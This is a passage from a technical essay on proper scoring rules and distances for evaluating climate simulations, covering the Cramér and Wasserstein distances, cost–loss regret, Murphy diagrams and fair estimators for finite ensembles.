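In their main counterexample, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, so G(x) = x, and there is a single observation y. One candidate simulation has the true distribution, and another puts all its probability on ½.

For the simulation at ½, the area between the CDFs is the distance |y − ½|, which averages ¼. For the true distribution, the area has two triangular parts, one on each side of y:

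y²/2 + (1 − y)²/2

The two parts each average 1/6, so the truth's expected area is ⅓. The simulation with no spread has an expected area of ¼, and because a smaller area is better, it scores better than the truth. If the range were 20 to 30°C, the simulation with no spread would score 2.5°C and the truth 3.3°C.

The Cramér distance squares the gap before integrating. For the simulation at ½, the gap is always 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing and the average is still ¼. For the true distribution, the integral is

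y³/3 + (1 − y)³/3

Each part averages 1/12, which gives 1/6, so the truth wins.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two CDFs, fails in the opposite direction and can favor a simulation that is much too spread out. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues compare the truth with a simulation that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1. The simulation's CDF is ½ everywhere between 0 and 1, so its largest gap from any single observation is ½. For the truth, the largest gap is the larger of y and 1 − y, which averages ¾, so the simulation gets a smaller expected distance than the truth. The table gives the expected values of all three distances against one observation.

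| Simulation | Area between the CDFs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Cramér distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution, uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| Everything at ½ | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last column, the values for both wrong simulations are 1/12 higher than the value for the truth, which is exactly the Cramér distance of each from the uniform distribution. This is a numerical example of step 4 of the proof.

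A single observation is an extreme case, so Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also ran computer simulations with more. For the area, they compared the true distribution with a forecast of k equally likely values spaced evenly inside the interval. With two observations, the exact expected area is 0.198 for the evenly spaced forecast and 0.229 for the true distribution. The evenly spaced forecast scored better for every k up to 25. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, a similar forecast that includes the end points scored better for k up to 5.

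### Why the square matters

The failure is easiest to explain at a single threshold x. The share of observations at or below x, Ĝ(x), varies by chance around the true probability G(x). The simulation's value, F(x), is fixed and is scored by its distance from Ĝ(x). The expected squared gap is smallest when F(x) equals the mean of Ĝ(x), which is G(x), but the expected absolute gap is smallest when F(x) equals the median of Ĝ(x), which usually differs from G(x).

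For rare events, the median share of exceedances can be far from the true probability in relative terms. If the true climate exceeds a certain temperature in 2% of years, the chance that none of thirty annual maxima exceeds it is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The median share of exceedances is therefore zero, and under the area the best simulated probability of exceeding that temperature is also zero.

By the same reasoning, the fault persists beyond k = 25. The medians at successive thresholds form a staircase with k steps, which is a valid CDF. For any continuous true distribution and any finite k, this staircase has a smaller expected area than the true CDF, though the margin shrinks as the record grows.

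Squaring the difference is also the only fix of this kind. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage that, for yes-or-no events, any symmetric divergence derived from a proper scoring rule must depend on the squared difference between the two probabilities. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* gives a similar result for the integral of |F − G| raised to a power p. Only the distance with p = 2, the Cramér distance, has what the paper calls unbiased sample gradients.

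A machine-learning program typically fits a model by drawing a small sample of data, working out how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce the distance from that sample, and repeating this many times. It arrives at the right answer only if the adjustments are correct on average. They are wrong on average for all Wasserstein distances, the simplest of which is the area between CDFs.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the program sees one day at a time. If the model's probability of rain is q, the area is 1 − q on a wet day and q on a dry one, so the average is 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q. This average falls as q falls, so the program ends with a model in which it never rains. Larger samples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The paper proves that for any sample size there is some yes-or-no case in which the average slope is wrong by at least 0.27, when the correct slope is 1 or −1.

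The effect also appeared in practice when the researchers trained a neural network to predict the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011, as a probability distribution. Training on the Cramér distance gave a lower Wasserstein loss on new songs than training on the Wasserstein loss itself. The researchers note that their theorems cover only the simple sampling procedure and do not rule out a more sophisticated one that avoids the effect.

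### Shared area and the Hellinger distance

Climate scientists often sort temperatures into bins and compare the shares in each bin. Perkins and colleagues scored models in this way, by the area that the simulated and observed histograms have in common:

Σ min(f, g)

The sum runs over the bins, where f is the simulated share and g is the observed share. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0, so higher is better here.

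With one observation, g is 1 in the observed bin and 0 elsewhere, so the score is the simulation's probability for the observed bin. Suppose the shares in the invented July are the true probabilities: 0.2 for 20–25°C, 0.5 for 25–30°C, 0.2 for 30–35°C and 0.1 for 35–40°C. The expected score of the true distribution is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34. A simulation with every day in the 25–30°C bin has an expected score of 0.5, the highest possible. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same fault in the linear score, which is the forecast density at the observed value and encourages forecasters to exaggerate the most likely values.

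With two observations, the truth already scores higher than the one-bin simulation, 0.54 against 0.50. But a simulation with shares of 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 scores higher still, at 0.555. It has no days above 35°C, so the error is now in the hot tail rather than across the whole distribution. Evaluators still use the overlap. *Evaluating the performance of GCM trajectories using Weather Type frequencies* (2026), a study of global climate models over the Iberian Peninsula, filters model runs by the overlap of daily distributions, keeping 16 and discarding 20.

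Palmer proposed the Hellinger distance for comparing long climate runs. It takes the square root of each share before comparing them:

√( ½ Σ (√f − √g)² )

Suppose there are two categories, such as hot and not hot, and the true probability of hot is 0.25. A simulation with that probability has an expected distance of 0.451 from a single observation. The expected distance is 0.377 for a simulation with a probability of 0.10, and 0.25 for one that is never hot.

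Thorarinsdottir and colleagues report from their computer simulations that a probability of 0.10 scores better than the true probability of 0.25 for k = 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations. Exact sums over all possible counts give the same result only for one and two observations. With five observations, the expected distance is 0.163 for 0.25, 0.204 for 0.10 and 0.152 for 0.20, so a false probability can still score better than the true one.

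Rescaling cannot make either measure proper. The shared area is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |f − g|. Waghmare and Ziegel class the total variation and Hellinger distances as f-divergences, a large family in which only the Kullback–Leibler divergence corresponds to a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery cite a stronger 1985 result by Robert Nau, that for distributions with densities no proper scoring rule ranks forecasts in the same order as either distance.

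### Other proper divergences

The Cramér distance is not the only proper choice. For bins, the sum of (f − g)² is the divergence of the Brier score and is proper for every k. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes from the logarithmic score, is

Σ g log(g/f)

The divergence of the logarithmic score is Σ g log(g/f), with the observed share g as the weight because the expected score averages over what actually happens. Gneiting and Raftery give this form, as do Waghmare and Ziegel. The preprint by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues swaps the two distributions, giving Σ f log(f/g), which is not that divergence. With a single observation, the swapped version would be infinite for any simulation that gave some probability to another bin.

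The correct version has a milder form of the same problem. It is infinite whenever the record has a value in a bin where the simulation has none. One observed day at 36°C gives an infinite divergence to a simulation that never passes 35°C, however good it is otherwise. An evaluator can avoid the infinity by using wider bins, but this loses detail.

Like the density scores that Matheson and Winkler criticized, the divergence ignores distance. Suppose a simulation puts 5% of July days in the 35–40°C bin instead of the true 10%. If the missing 5% falls in the 30–35°C bin, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.025. If it falls in the 20–25°C bin, the divergence is the same, although the simulation has turned very hot days into cool ones. With each day placed at the middle of its bin, the Cramér distance is 0.0125°C in the first case and 0.0375°C in the second.

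The Dawid–Sebastiani divergence avoids bins by using only means and variances (and covariances, when there are several variables). For one variable, with means m and variances v, it is

v_G/v_F − log(v_G/v_F) + (m_F − m_G)²/v_F − 1

Without the terms in the variance ratio, a modeller could make the divergence as small as desired by inflating the simulated variance. The logarithm removes that incentive. The divergence heavily penalises simulations with too little spread. Simulation B, which stays close to the average, gets 9.0 against the invented July record, while a simulation with too much spread by the same factor would get 1.6.

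The divergence depends only on the mean and variance. A July with five days at 24.1°C and five at 31.9°C gets a value of about 0.0001, which is almost perfect. So the divergence is proper but not strictly proper. The squared difference between the means is also proper, although it doesn't measure differences in spread.

Propriety is therefore a minimum requirement. It guarantees that no wrong distribution scores better than the true one on average, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score should depend on how the forecasts will be used. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues choose the Cramér distance for real-valued variables because it is the only available divergence that meets all four of their requirements.

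### The case for keeping improper distances

The faults shrink as the record gets longer. This is easiest to quantify for the Wasserstein distance of order 2, which many climate studies use. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the sorted simulated values and the sorted observed ones. If the truth is uniform, the uniform distribution with the lowest expected squared distance has a width of 1 − 1/k times the true width, where k is the number of observations. That width is zero with one observation, 90% of the true width with ten, and 97% with thirty. For an evaluator with thirty annual maxima, an error of 3% matters little if the models' spreads differ by a fifth. With ten observations, or with models that differ only slightly, the fault can decide the ranking. Days in the same warm spell also carry less information than independent ones, so a record can be effectively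 shorter than its number of days suggests.

Propriety is a condition on rankings, but distances are also used in tests. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the distance is larger than chance would produce if the simulation were right. The expected distance of ¾ for the truth is not a problem there, because the test takes it into account when setting the limit for rejection. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues say that their objections depend on the task and may not apply to testing.

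Another argument for the Wasserstein distance is that it is easy to interpret. If the simulated distribution is a heap of earth and the observed one is a trench to fill, the distance of order 1 is the average distance the earth must travel under the best plan. For temperatures, it is the average number of degrees by which the simulated values must change. Vissio, Lembo and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking IPCC Model Performance Using the Wasserstein Distance*, proposed the order-2 version for climate models because it is a true metric, uses the whole distribution and extends to several variables at once. They also note that it requires heavy computation and that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their record had one value per variable per day from 1997 to 2014, about 6,600 days, so the lack of propriety is a minor concern in the one-variable comparisons.

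The Cramér distance shares some of these advantages. Its square root is also a metric, and the energy distance extends the Cramér distance to several variables. The Wasserstein distances still have an advantage in sensitivity to spread. Resin and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions, errors in spread make up a growing share of the Wasserstein distance (raised to the power of its order) as the order rises.

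The squared order-2 distance also splits exactly into the squared difference between the means, the squared difference between the standard deviations, and a remainder for the shape. For simulation B, the total is 8.0 square degrees, of which 0 comes from the mean, 7.7 from the spread and 0.3 from the shape. *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation* (Chen, King and Yu, 2026) uses this split to redraw the Taylor diagram, a plot on which climate scientists compare many models. The new diagram needs only the two distributions, not the matching pairs of simulated and observed values that the usual one requires, so the samples can differ in size. However, it leaves out errors in the mean.

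These strengths help describe an error, whereas propriety matters when choosing between models. An evaluator with a short record can rank the simulations by the Cramér distance, then use the Wasserstein split to identify what is wrong with each.

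## What the distance means for people who act on weather information

In practice, evaluators choose between simulations that are all wrong, and knowing that a score is proper does not show them how much an error matters. In a simplified world, the Cramér distance is proportional to the money people would lose by trusting the simulation when they decide whether to protect themselves against the weather.

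### The cost of trusting a wrong probability

Suppose a fruit grower will lose a crop worth 1 unit if tomorrow's maximum temperature exceeds 35°C. Shade nets would prevent the whole loss, but putting them up costs c, a number between 0 and 1. If the probability of exceeding 35°C is q, the grower's expected cost is c with the nets and q without them. The grower therefore minimizes expected cost by putting up the nets when q exceeds c. Meteorologists call c the cost–loss ratio. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, attribute the model to a 1922 paper by Ångström.

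Suppose the true probability is q but the grower trusts a simulation that gives p. The grower's regret is the extra expected cost of acting on p instead of q.

- If c lies outside the interval between p and q, both probabilities lead to the same decision and the regret is zero.
- If p < c < q, the grower leaves the crop uncovered and expects to lose q when the nets would have cost c. The regret is q − c.
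- If q < c < p, the grower pays c for nets when going without would have cost only q on average. The regret is c − q.

The regret is therefore |q − c| when c lies between p and q, and zero otherwise. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the regrets for four growers are as follows.

| Cost–loss ratio c | Decision when trusting p = 0.1 | Expected cost | Lowest possible expected cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
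| 0.05 | Protect | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.15 | Do not protect | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | Do not protect | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | Do not protect | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Plotted against c, the regret is a triangle. It jumps to |p − q| at c = p and falls in a straight line to zero at c = q. Its area is the average regret of a population whose cost–loss ratios range evenly from 0 to 1:

∫ |q − c| dc (from p to q) = (p − q)²/2

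In the example, the average loss across all growers is 0.02, because a fifth of them make the wrong decision and lose 0.1 each on average. The loss grows with the square of the error in the probability because a bigger error misleads more people and also increases their average loss.

### From one threshold to a whole distribution

Other people care about other temperatures. For a threshold x, the simulated probability of a higher maximum is 1 − F(x) and the true one is 1 − G(x), so the average regret is (F(x) − G(x))²/2. If users are spread evenly over thresholds as well as cost–loss ratios, their total regret is

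½ ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

The Cramér distance is twice this total. The result is the same for people who need protection when the temperature falls *below* a threshold, because the probabilities differ by the same amount.

Simulation B in the invented July, which stays close to the average, has a Cramér distance of 0.52°C. If each one-degree stretch of the temperature scale has 100 users with €1,000 at stake each, and the ten observed days give the true distribution, the total regret is half the distance times 100 × €1,000, or €26,000 a day. For simulation A, which has a realistic warm spell, the regret is €1,000 a day.

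The CRPS measures regret against a stricter standard, that of people who know what the weather will be and protect themselves only on the days when they need to. A user who protects unnecessarily loses c, and one who fails to protect when needed loses 1 − c. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) uses these two penalties as the basic unit of scoring. Averaged evenly over c, the penalty is half the Brier score, so the CRPS is twice the total of this average over all thresholds. The mean CRPS of simulation B is 2.72°C, which corresponds to €136,000 a day. Of this, €110,000 comes from not knowing which days will be hot, and would remain even with the true distribution.

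Published versions of this result differ in their constants, which does not affect rankings. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, double both penalties, so their average is the full Brier score. Flores and colleagues do not double them, so their average is half the Brier score, but they equate it with the full score.

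### The same sum, taken over quantiles

The total can also be computed by adding over thresholds at each cost–loss ratio first, then over the ratios. A user with ratio c protects against exceeding x when 1 − F(x) is greater than c, that is, when x is below the quantile of F at level 1 − c. (The quantile at level 0.8 is the temperature that the maximum stays at or below 80% of the time.) *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that such a user can act equally well on the probability or the quantile.

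This form suits people who choose an amount instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a city pays 0.2 for each degree of cooling capacity and 1 for each degree of shortfall on a hot day. The city should buy capacity up to the 0.8 quantile, which is 31°C in the observed July and 29°C in simulation B. The expected daily cost is 6.8 for a capacity of 31°C and 7.0 for 29°C, so trusting B costs the city an extra 0.2 a day.

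Compared with perfect foresight, a city that buys up to a when the maximum turns out to be y loses

- α(y − a) if y is above a
- (1 − α)(a − y) if y is below a

where α = 1 − c. This is the quantile loss. The CRPS is twice its average over all levels α from 0 to 1. The Cramér distance is likewise twice the average regret of cities with different costs, when each compares its choice with the one it would have made from the true distribution.

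### Decision problems behind other scores

Any decision problem with bounded losses gives a proper score, so the link between scores and decisions extends beyond the CRPS. A person chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast F, and the score of F is the loss that results. If the true distribution is G, acting on G gives the lowest expected loss by definition, so the score is proper.

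Conversely, every proper score comes from some decision problem, though in this general form the result is nearly trivial. The action is the choice of which distribution to report, and the loss is the score. Someone who believes G minimizes their expected loss by reporting G, and their loss is then the original score.

A much more informative version holds for yes-or-no events. Subject to technical conditions, every proper score for such an event is a weighted sum of the regrets of cost–loss users with different cost ratios, and the scores differ only in their weights. The Brier score weights all ratios equally. The logarithmic score gives a user with cost ratio c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a user with c = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with c = 0.5. Flores and colleagues trace this result through three works. Shuford, Albert and Massengill wrote proper scores as integrals in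 1966, Savage interpreted the variable of integration as a rate of substitution in 1971, and Schervish recognised in 1989 that the integral runs over decision problems with different cost ratios.

Ehm and colleagues explain that no comparably short list of basic decisions exists for forecasts of three or more categories. The CRPS still has a simple interpretation because it adds up yes-or-no forecasts. Its assumed population has equal stakes at every threshold and every cost–loss ratio, and an evaluator can change either weighting. (Weights on extreme thresholds raise problems of their own.)

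The model also assumes that users take the probability at face value. A grower who has noticed over several summers that events forecast at 10% happen 30% of the time will put up the nets when the forecast is 10%, and will lose less than the calculation suggests. Users of climate projections for 2060 have no such experience, so the assumption is more realistic for them.

### A lower distance does not help everyone

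A lower Cramér distance means less regret in total, for this population. Some of its members may still be worse off.

Suppose July maxima can only be 28, 32 or 36°C. Simulation C has too many fairly hot days, and simulation D has too few very hot ones.

| | Probability above 30°C | Probability above 34°C | Cramér distance (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Simulation C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.160 |
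| Simulation D | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.026 |

D has a much lower distance than C. But suppose a hospital loses 1 on each day above 34°C and can prevent that loss for 0.05. With C it protects itself every day, which is the right decision, at a daily cost of 0.05. With D it never protects itself, and its expected daily cost doubles to 0.10. Every user with the same threshold and a cost-loss ratio between 0.02 and 0.10 would also do better with C, even though C ranks last.

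Even at a single threshold, two simulations can have the same score and harm different people. If the true probability is 0.3, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same squared error. The first misleads users with cost-loss ratios between 0.1 and 0.3, for whom protection is fairly cheap relative to the loss it prevents, and the second misleads those with ratios between 0.3 and 0.5. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) makes the general point that the CRPS does not distinguish between forecasts whose errors differ only in sign.

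Real cost–loss ratios are probably not spread evenly. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning ensemble model of that name, gives 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather, since precautions are often cheap compared with the damage. It argues that the Brier score gives much of its weight to decision thresholds that are irrelevant in practice. If the average covers only ratios from 0.01 to 0.2, the two forecasts no longer tie. The forecast of 0.1 has an average regret of 0.079, and the forecast of 0.5 has none, because it leads everyone in that range to protect, as they should.

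A single user's regret at a threshold x can't exceed |F(x) − G(x)|, which is the regret of a user whose ratio is right next to the simulated probability. Integrating this maximum over all thresholds gives the area between the CDFs, the measure that Ferson and colleagues proposed. Integrating the average user's regret instead gives half the Cramér distance.

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove a related guarantee for dated forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, each forecast matches how often the outcomes occurred on the occasions when it was issued. Foster and Hart show that calibration is equivalent to having no regret in any decision problem with bounded stakes, where regret is the loss from trusting the forecasts instead of those frequencies. Calibration therefore protects users against misleading probabilities but not against uninformative ones, since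 a forecaster who gives the long-term average every day can also be calibrated. Foster and Hart also construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom has the more informative forecasts under the quadratic score and the other under a different proper score.

### Checking all users at once

An evaluator who doesn't know the users can plot the average regret for each cost–loss ratio instead of reducing it to one number. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in 1977. Each forecaster has one curve, lower is better, and the area under the curve is half the mean Brier score. A forecaster whose curve is never above another's is at least as good for every cost–loss user, and therefore under every proper score for that event, which is called forecast dominance.

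When two free-running simulations are judged against the same G, one dominates the other across all thresholds only if, at every temperature, its CDF lies between G and the other's CDF or equals one of them. This is because two simulated probabilities on the same side of the true probability at a given threshold mislead the same kind of user, and the closer one misleads fewer of them. If they are on opposite sides, each misleads users whom the other does not.

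Dominance is a demanding condition. In the invented July, simulation A has a Cramér distance 26 times smaller than B's and still does not dominate it. A has one day at 21°C, while the coldest observed maximum is 22°C. Someone who needs protection when the maximum stays below 22°C, and can buy it for less than a tenth of the loss, would buy it unnecessarily if they relied on A and rightly go without it if they relied on B. Nobody would choose B for that reason, so a failure of dominance is sometimes trivial, and the evaluator has to look at where the curves cross and by how much.

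If two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, theory guarantees that the better-informed one dominates. Real forecasters rarely meet these conditions. Ehm and colleagues reanalysed an artificial data set in which ten forecasters gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 possible pairs. One of the ten had the lowest curve over a wide range of ratios, but four others each had the lowest curve, without ties, at some other ratios.

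A clearer case comes from a comparison of two statistical methods for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre in the north-western United States. Both methods forecast the 0.9 quantile over 5,136 hours in 2003, and with both, wind speeds stayed below the forecast about 90% of the time, as they should. The more elaborate method, which took account of changing wind regimes, achieved this with a lower average quantile, 9.2 metres per second against 9.7 for the simpler one. It also did better on the Murphy diagram.

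Loveday and colleagues compared the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's automated thunderstorm probabilities for the summer of 2022–2023 with its official ones, which meteorologists produce by editing the automated forecasts. Over the tropical waters north of Australia, one day ahead, the official forecasts were as good as the automated ones or better for most users. They were worse for users who act at probabilities between 22% and 29%, because forecasters kept the probability below 30% when the Bureau's outlook put thunderstorms in the "possible" category. Many forecasts that would otherwise have been higher ended up just under 30%, which helped users who act at 30% or more and harmed those who act slightly below it. A single average score would have shown only the net result.

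In a simulated experiment by the same team, one forecaster halved all the true probabilities and another added random noise to them. The first had the better (lower) mean Brier score, 0.106 against 0.108, but a score focused on users who act at a probability of around 20% would have put the second ahead.

Murphy diagrams do not show what is wrong with a forecast. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a high curve can come from systematic over- or underprediction or from poor separation of risky days from safe ones, and recommends other diagrams for telling which problem is present.

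### Evidence from weather forecasts

Meteorologists often plot relative economic value instead of regret. Relative economic value is the saving from using a forecast rather than long-term averages, as a share of the saving from perfect foresight. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses it to compare an AI ensemble with a deterministic (single-value) forecast. For unusually strong winds one day ahead, the ensemble reached a peak value of 0.34, against 0.23 for the deterministic forecast. The ensemble had value for cost–loss ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, and the deterministic forecast had value from 0.08 to 0.28. The small group of users with ratios between 0.25 and 0.28 was therefore better off with the deterministic forecast, despite its lower peak. By day 7, neither system had any value for strong winds.

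A larger disagreement appears in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* by Raeth and Ludwig, which compares two ensembles of 50 members for the year 2021 with forecasts up to 15 days ahead. One is the operational ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The other is ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. Raeth and Ludwig put both on the same grid of 1.5 degrees and applied them to three decisions in Europe:

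- **Frost.** A grower decides whether to protect plants that die below a threshold between −4 and 4°C. The damage shrinks steadily to zero over the next three degrees.
- **Heat.** An authority decides whether to take protective measures, with thresholds from 30 to 38°C.
- **Wind power.** A wind farm operator promises to deliver one of ten amounts of power or switches the turbines off. Falling short of the promise brings a penalty.

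For frost and heat, they also varied the relative cost of a missed event and a needless precaution.

The two ensembles had similar CRPS values for temperature, and the values were nearly equal at 15 days. Yet for the frost decision at 15 days, ArchesWeatherGen led to costs up to 15% lower for plants that tolerate some frost and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones. For heat at ten days, its costs were up to 9% lower at high thresholds. The differences were small in the wind power task.

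The theory predicts this pattern. When two CRPS values are nearly equal, advantages for some users may be cancelling out disadvantages for others. The wind power decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, and errors matter about equally throughout that range, so it resembles the evenly spread population of users behind the CRPS. Raeth and Ludwig give much the same explanation.

The size of the effects is less certain. The percentages are the extremes among many combinations of threshold and cost, for a single year. Raeth and Ludwig invented plausible cost functions because they could find no real ones in explicit form. They also judged the operational ensemble against its own centre's analysis but ArchesWeatherGen against the ERA5 reanalysis. This is common practice, but the different references may account for part of a small difference.

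Their main measure is the cost gap, the absolute difference between the cost a user expected from the forecast and the cost the user paid. The reversals are larger on this measure, from 19% better to 15% worse for frost. However, they calculate the gap for each observation before averaging, which makes the measure improper. For example, if an unprotected user has a true 10% chance of losing 1, a forecast of 10% leads the user to expect a cost of 0.1. The gap is then 0.1 nine times in ten and 0.9 otherwise, which averages 0.18. A forecast of no risk has an average gap of only 0.10. The costs users actually paid are better evidence because they form a proper score.

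Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, studied a decision unrelated to weather, in which a seafood distributor chooses each month how much tuna to buy before it knows demand, and pays to store whatever it can't sell. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the order of the test cases by the CRPS of the demand forecasts matched their order by the resulting profits. Tau is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. It was −0.22 in one part of the data and 0.51 in the other.

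They then trained a neural network to stretch some parts of the demand scale and compress others before calculating the CRPS, which gives some thresholds more weight. They prove that this kind of stretching keeps the score proper. With the learned weights, tau rose to 0.70 and 0.79. Tau compares individual cases, and a month's profit also depends on prices, so a low tau does not directly show how often the CRPS would pick the wrong forecasting model. Still, the unweighted CRPS was clearly a poor guide to profit here.

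### When the decision is known

The tuna example has an exact solution that needs no training. Suppose the distributor buys at 6, sells at 10 and pays 2 to store each unsold unit. Each unit of missed demand costs 4 in lost profit, and each surplus unit costs 8. The best purchase is the quantile of demand at level 4/(4 + 8), or one third. Compared with perfect foresight, the loss is 12 times the quantile loss at that level. This gives the distributor a proper score, whose level and multiplier change with each month's prices. The CRPS averages the quantile loss over all levels, most of which do not matter to this buyer. A learned weighting is useful when an evaluator can observe the profits but does not know the rule that produces them.

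The same reply applies to the frost and heat results. They count against using the CRPS for a particular grower or city, not against proper scores, because the grower's cost is itself a proper score. When someone knows the range of plausible costs but not the exact figure, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the regret over only that range, for example from 5% to 20%.

Scoring for one user also has drawbacks. The hospital with c = 0.05 gets the same result from a forecast of 6% as from one of 90%, because it protects itself either way. Its score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and the score distinguishes two forecasts only on days when they fall on opposite sides of 5%. A record long enough to compare them by the CRPS may include few such days. The model that scores best could also be badly wrong at other thresholds, which matters if the hospital later finds a cheaper precaution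 and its threshold falls.

Many evaluators can't identify a specific user. Ehm and colleagues mention national and international weather centres, whose forecasts serve many communities, and cases where costs are unknown or confidential. Climate modellers are in a similar position, because most people who will use a simulation of the 2060s haven't yet decided what to build. For them, an even spread of users is a reasonable default, provided they also check how the ranking changes under other spreads.

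## Small samples, ensemble size and imperfect observations

The guarantee of propriety and the regret calculations both assume that the evaluator knows the simulated distribution F exactly. In practice the evaluator has M simulated values and K observed ones, and two finite samples differ even when they come from the same climate. The average difference depends on M, so a mediocre model with many runs can score better than a good model with only one.

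### The distance between two samples

Write F̂ for the empirical distribution of the M simulated values and Ĝ for that of the K observed values. At a threshold x, F̂(x) is the share of simulated values at or below x. Like the share of heads in M coin tosses, it varies around the true probability F(x), with variance F(1 − F)/M. The variance of Ĝ(x) is G(1 − G)/K. If all the values are independent, the variances add, and the expected squared gap is

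E(F̂ − Ĝ)² = (F − G)² + F(1 − F)/M + G(1 − G)/K

Integrating over all x gives the expected distance between the samples:

∫ (F − G)² dx + (1/M) ∫ F(1 − F) dx + (1/K) ∫ G(1 − G) dx

The integral of (F − G)² is the true Cramér distance. The terms with M and K come from sampling alone and are never negative.

For a normal distribution, the integral of F(1 − F) is 0.564σ. Thirty simulated years and thirty observed years give thirty annual maxima each, so a perfect model has an average distance of 0.564σ × (1/30 + 1/30), or 0.038σ, although its true distance is zero. Annual maxima are usually somewhat skewed, but this changes the integral only slightly. For the Gumbel distribution, a common choice for maxima, it is 0.54σ.

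If another institute runs its model ten times, it has 300 simulated maxima. The expected distance for a flawless model with that many values is 0.021σ, which is 0.017σ lower than for a flawless model with one run. A small error m in the mean adds about 0.28m²/σ to the distance, so the model with ten runs can have a mean bias of up to about 0.24σ and still score better, on average, than a flawless model with one run. If annual maxima have a standard deviation of 2°C, this bias is about half a degree.

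The term with M is also smaller when the simulated distribution is narrow, so the distance favours simulations with too little spread. The earlier proof of k-propriety does not rule this out, because it assumes that F is known. For normal data with the correct mean, the expected distance is lowest when the simulated standard deviation is 0.83 times the true one for ten simulated values, 0.94 times for thirty and 0.99 times for 300.

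*On the effect of ensemble size* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) showed that the expected CRPS of an ensemble with m members exceeds that of an infinite ensemble by E|X − X′|/(2m), where X and X′ are two different members. A flawless ensemble of ten members therefore scores 10% above an infinite one, and a flawless ensemble of 50 scores 2% above it. Going from ten members to 50 would lower the CRPS of such an ensemble by about 7% without any improvement to the model.

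Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calculated the ensemble standard deviation that gives the best expected CRPS when the true standard deviation is 1. It is 0.38 for two members, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight, so the uncorrected CRPS rewards small ensembles for being too narrow. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) reports that the uncorrected logarithmic score instead favours ensembles that are too wide.

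### Fair estimators

The bias has a simple source. The Cramér distance subtracts half the average gap between two independent draws from the simulation. When a computer averages |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all M² pairs of simulated values, M of these pairs match a value with itself and have a gap of zero, so the average is too small. Dividing the sum by M(M − 1) instead of M² removes the error, and the same change works for the observations:

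(1/MK) ΣΣ |xᵢ − yⱼ| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ| − (1/(2K(K − 1))) ΣΣ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

If the values are independent, the expected value of this estimator is the true Cramér distance whenever M and K are at least two. Singh, Brunstein and colleagues (2026) use it, under the name Cramér–von Mises distance, to test machine-learning climate simulations in *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations*. For each grid point and day of the year, they compare 50 simulated values (five members for each of ten years) with the ten values in the ERA5 reanalysis. They treat each reanalysis year as one draw from the climate, which assumes that the climate did not change between 2015 and 2024.

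The fair estimator can be negative. In the earlier example, the simulated temperatures were 20 and 24°C and the observed ones 21 and 23°C. The average gap between a simulated and an observed value is still 2, but half the average gap between simulated values rises from 1 to 2, and half the average gap between observed values rises from 0.5 to 1. The fair distance is therefore 2 − 2 − 1 = −1°C, compared with 0.5°C before. A negative result means that the samples are closer together than two random samples from one distribution would be on average. The true distance for a perfect model is zero, so an unbiased estimate must be negative for some samples to balance the positive ones. Replacing negative values with zero would bring the bias back.

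The fair CRPS corrects only the ensemble's term, because there is one observation:

(1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value, averaged over random draws of both the members and the outcome, is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome. The fair CRPS evaluates the distribution from which the members were drawn, while the ordinary CRPS evaluates the members as a complete forecast.

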